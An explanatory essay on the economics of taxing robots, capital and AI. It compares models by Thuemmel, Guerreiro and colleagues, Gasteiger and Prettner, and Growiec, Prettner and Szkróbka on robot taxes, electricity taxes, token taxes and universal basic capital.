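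Jacobs and Thuemmel's 2022 results do not contradict Prettner and Strulik's warning that subsidies may reduce education. In Jacobs and Thuemmel's model, low-skilled workers pay income tax as well as graduates, so graduates do not pay for the whole subsidy, and a larger subsidy does raise the number of people who study. The open question in that model is how large the subsidy should be.

In Jacobs and Thuemmel's 2022 model, anyone can get a degree if the subsidy is large enough, and low-skilled workers gain something directly from technology that makes graduates more productive. Neither is true in Prettner and Strulik's model. If a subsidy there fails to increase the number of graduates, it does more harm, because low-skilled workers can gain from new technology only through transfers.

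## Should governments tax robots or capital?

A robot tax changes how much firms automate because it applies only to machines that replace workers. A capital income tax applies to the returns on all capital, including buildings, ordinary machinery and company shares, so it doesn't make robots more expensive relative to other investments.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show the difference in a model of competing firms. Each firm chooses what share of its jobs to automate with AI. Every automated job saves money, but each further job is harder to automate than the last. Dismissed workers spend less, and the lost sales are spread across all the firms in the market, so a firm that automates ignores most of the damage. As a result, firms automate more than is good even for their own owners.

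For one of their charts, they assume that seven firms can each replace workers with AI that costs 30 per cent of the wage. Each replacement reduces total sales in the market by 35 per cent of a wage, but the firm responsible bears only a seventh of that loss. By their formula, each firm automates 65 per cent of its jobs, although total profit would be highest if each automated 35 per cent.

A proportional tax on profits does not change how much firms automate here. If every firm keeps 60 per cent of its profit, the choice that earned the most before tax still earns the most after tax. A charge on each automated job reduces automation because it makes AI more expensive relative to a worker. If the charge is 30 per cent of the wage, equal to the sales a firm's rivals lose when it automates a job, firms stop automating at 35 per cent. A basic income does not change how much firms automate, since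 it adds the same amount to spending whatever they do.

The model has no savers, and firms never have to raise money for their machines, so a tax on returns cannot discourage investment. The usual objection to taxing capital is that it can reduce investment, as happens in models where people decide how much to save.

### How high should a robot tax be?

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that governments should not tax the goods firms use in production, provided they can tax everything else flexibly enough. Under that condition, a tax on robots wastes resources, and governments can redistribute through the income tax without that waste. Anyone who proposes a robot tax therefore has to explain why the income tax is not enough.

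In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) argue that a robot tax can help the government redistribute income when it sees people's incomes but not their occupations. In their model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. If the government is generous to low earners in order to help routine workers, non-routine workers can cut their hours, earn the same low income and collect the same help. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups and makes this less tempting, so the government can be more generous.

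The argument applies to people who can no longer change occupation. Young people in the model choose between routine and non-routine work before they start working, and generous support for routine workers would draw more young people into jobs that robots are taking over. In the paper's 2020 revision, the best robot tax for the United States is 7 per cent in the first decade, 3 per cent in the second, 1 per cent in the third and zero once today's workers have retired. This resembles Prettner and Strulik's finding that redistribution reliably helps the poor only when the share of graduates has stopped changing.

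The government would find it hard to keep to this plan. Every later decade would also have routine workers who could no longer retrain, and the government would be tempted to tax robots again for their benefit. If young people expected that, fewer would train for non-routine work.

Thuemmel (2018), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, gives the same reason for a tax but divides workers into three groups. Routine workers earn more than manual workers whose jobs are hard to automate, but less than non-routine professionals. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between routine workers and professionals but widens the one between routine and manual workers, so the best policy could in principle be a subsidy.

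Using American data, Thuemmel found that the best tax rate on robots is 1.8 per cent if nobody can change occupation, with a gain worth $21.14 per person per year. If people can switch, some non-routine workers move into the jobs the tax protects and undo part of its effect on wages. The best rate then falls to 0.86 per cent and the gain to $9.22. As robots become cheaper, inequality grows, but the best rate and the gain shrink almost to zero. Thuemmel concluded that the paper "does not provide a strong case" for taxing robots.

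These rates depend heavily on how economists set up the model. According to Thuemmel, an earlier version of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues had rates of up to 10 per cent, or 30 per cent with a simpler income tax. By contrast, Angelini and colleagues find that the best robot tax rises over time in a model where the only wage tax is flat.

Nakatani and Miyamoto found that the best long-run tax rate was zero for both robots and capital income. They compared the economy's long-run state before and after robots become 50 per cent more productive, so they could not detect the benefits of a temporary tax like the one above. In their model, capitalists, who make up 1 per cent of the population, do all the saving. When the government taxes their returns, they invest less until the after-tax return is back to its original level. The smaller capital stock then lowers skilled workers' pay.

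Cutting the capital income tax from 2.2 per cent to zero maximises total welfare, raising it by 0.13 per cent, but leaves unskilled workers worse off. A low robot tax would help them. The optimal capital tax of zero depends on the low starting rate, which Nakatani and Miyamoto chose to match the small revenue from American capital gains taxes. They report, without giving figures, that a positive rate becomes optimal if capital and labour start out with equal tax rates.

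### When investment comes out of wages

Gasteiger and Prettner (2020) make a different argument for the tax in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*. People in their model work in one period and live off their savings in the next, so they save only out of wages. Robots compete with workers, so adding robots lowers wages, which reduces savings and investment, and output per person eventually stops growing. If people also saved out of their returns on capital, automation could sustain growth indefinitely.

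A robot tax steers savings towards traditional machines, which make workers more productive. Wages rise, so the next generation saves more and the stock of traditional capital grows. The government also pays the revenue to workers, who save part of it. Beyond a certain rate, the tax reduces the return on capital so much that output falls. With the main set of parameters, welfare is highest at a tax rate of 55 per cent.

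That is about thirty times Thuemmel's higher figure, but the tax applies to very little, because robots make up well under 1 per cent of all capital in this calibration. In the paper's charts, the tax raises output per worker by only about 0.1 per cent, and the welfare gain is a few hundredths of a per cent of output. The tax also cannot start lasting growth, because investment still comes only out of wages.

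The benefit of higher savings disappears in the March 2017 version of Prettner and Strulik's model, where firms can draw on world capital markets instead of relying on domestic savings. Gasteiger and Prettner acknowledge that the slower innovation a robot tax causes in Prettner and Strulik's model also leaves future generations poorer.

### Taxing electricity instead

To collect a robot tax, a government has to decide what counts as a robot, and software is even harder to identify and measure. Gasteiger, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Electricity Use of Automation or How to Tax Robots?*, suggest taxing electricity, which utilities already meter. Firms in their model choose between traditional capital and automation capital, both of which use electricity. If automation capital uses more electricity per dollar invested, the tax makes it less attractive relative to traditional capital, as a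 robot tax would.

They estimate that industrial robots use 2.05 kilowatt-hours per dollar of capital, compared with 1.54 for American manufacturing capital, and conclude that robots probably meet the condition. But the robot figure adds up 14 years of use, while the manufacturing figure covers only 2018. In a single year, their robot uses about 0.15 kilowatt-hours per dollar, roughly a tenth of the manufacturing average. That average also includes energy other than electricity, so the right comparison remains uncertain, and an electricity tax might favour robots. Gasteiger and colleagues left the question open for AI.

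### When AI can do high-skilled work

Prettner has since dropped the assumption that high-skilled work is safe from automation, in two papers with Jakub Growiec and Maciej Szkróbka. Strulik did not co-write either.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides people into cognitive and manual workers. Traditional capital raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay, and AI lowers it. The paper's tax argument is similar to that of Guerreiro and colleagues. As long as the government has to stop cognitive workers from claiming support meant for manual workers, it should tax traditional capital and subsidise AI, because AI narrows the pay gap. If AI lowers cognitive pay so much that the government instead has to stop manual workers from claiming support meant for cognitive workers, it should tax AI and subsidise traditional capital. A basic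 income does not change this result.

In the model by Growiec and colleagues, the policy reverses when manual workers would be tempted to claim support meant for cognitive workers. They describe this turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, but nobody in the model can change type. The paper does not estimate when the reversal might happen or how high the tax should be.

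The second paper, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In its framework, production needs both physical capital, such as buildings, machines, computers and robots, and instructions that tell it what to do, and neither is much use without the other. Either people or AI can supply the instructions.

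As long as some essential tasks need people, human work is scarce and workers earn a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all of these tasks, the economy no longer depends on human work. AI software can spread quickly to all available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input. The share of income going to owners of physical capital rises towards 100 per cent, and the shares going to workers and AI software fall towards zero.

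This differs from Prettner and Strulik's 2020 analysis because AI can now replace high-skilled workers too. In the first calibration of the March 2017 paper, wages still make up about 45 per cent of income in the long run, so a government can raise plenty of money by taxing them, and people who get a degree can share in the gains. If AI can do graduates' work as well, a degree no longer lets people share in the gains, and wage taxes eventually raise very little.

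Capital is also much less equally distributed than income. Growiec and colleagues cite American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

### Why a tax on AI services fades in importance

Some economists have proposed a token tax, which is a charge on the use of AI models. It is named after the small units of text that language models process. Growiec and colleagues expect that it could at first reduce inequality more than a capital income tax, because a handful of companies own the leading models. In the long run it does little to reduce inequality, because AI software earns a shrinking share of income.

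Their production function shows why. Write K for physical capital and S for the supply of instructions, almost all of which comes from AI. In a simple case, with equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of substitution of one half, the shares of income are

physical capital: S/(K + S)

AI software: K/(K + S)

If K and S are equal, each earns half of all income. If S grows to ten times K, software's share falls to 9 per cent, because software is then so abundant that a little more of it adds almost nothing to output.

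Software's share will keep falling only if software keeps growing faster than hardware. Yet Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which would keep software's share constant and preserve the token tax's base. AI companies with enough market power could also charge more than their software contributes to output. The prediction that wages lose their share is more secure, because it requires only that AI replace human work and grow faster than human work does.

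### Sharing capital or sharing its income

Growiec and colleagues favour two policies. Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in the economy's capital. People receive the income from their stake but cannot sell it. Universal basic income gives everyone the same unconditional payment. In the version they favour, a tax on capital funds this payment, which rises with capital income.

In principle, a capital tax and universal basic capital can fund the same payments. If capital earns an average of $10,000 per person, a 30 per cent tax on that income funds a payment of $3,000 each, and so does dividing 30 per cent of the capital equally. But under the tax, the original owners keep the capital and have reason to hide it, move it or lobby for smaller payments. Payments from universal basic capital grow automatically with the capital stock.

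How a government acquires the capital also matters. Growiec and colleagues discuss one proposal to make large firms hand over some of their shares to a public fund. Investors who expected this might treat it as another tax.

The table shows their assessment of each policy's long-run effects, compared with doing nothing. In every row but the first, the government pays out the revenue as a basic income.

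| Policy | Ownership of capital | Income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Lower, but a weaker or less certain effect |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Lower, but a weaker or less certain effect |
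| Tax on AI services | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Under the permit scheme, the state collects the money before anyone builds the machines, which makes evasion harder. Land cannot move abroad, but natural resources currently earn less than 5 per cent of income. A constant consumption tax does not discourage investment, but it misses any output that AI systems use for purposes other than human consumption.

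The framework assumes that people keep saving enough to pay for new capital, whatever the tax. It can therefore compare how policies affect inequality, but it cannot show how high a capital income tax should be. Nakatani and Miyamoto's zero rate depends on capitalists investing less when the government taxes them, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other. Growiec and colleagues also assume that AI does not seize people's property. If it did, no redistribution policy would matter.

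### Capital that moves abroad

If only one country taxes capital, it may drive that capital away. Companies can put their computers and robots elsewhere, and multinationals can shift their profits to tax havens. Gasteiger and Prettner wrote that their results on robot taxes apply only to a large group of countries acting together, such as the whole OECD. Otherwise firms could produce with robots abroad and export the goods back to the country with the tax.

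Growiec and colleagues likewise argue that both of their preferred policies would work better with international coordination. Without coordination, a government could base firms' contributions to a public capital fund on their sales in the country, since a firm that moves its machines abroad still wants to sell to the same customers.

Many countries also own little of the relevant capital. If foreigners own most of the computers, robots and AI software in a country, the income from them goes abroad. This may even lower inequality among residents, but it leaves less income to share.
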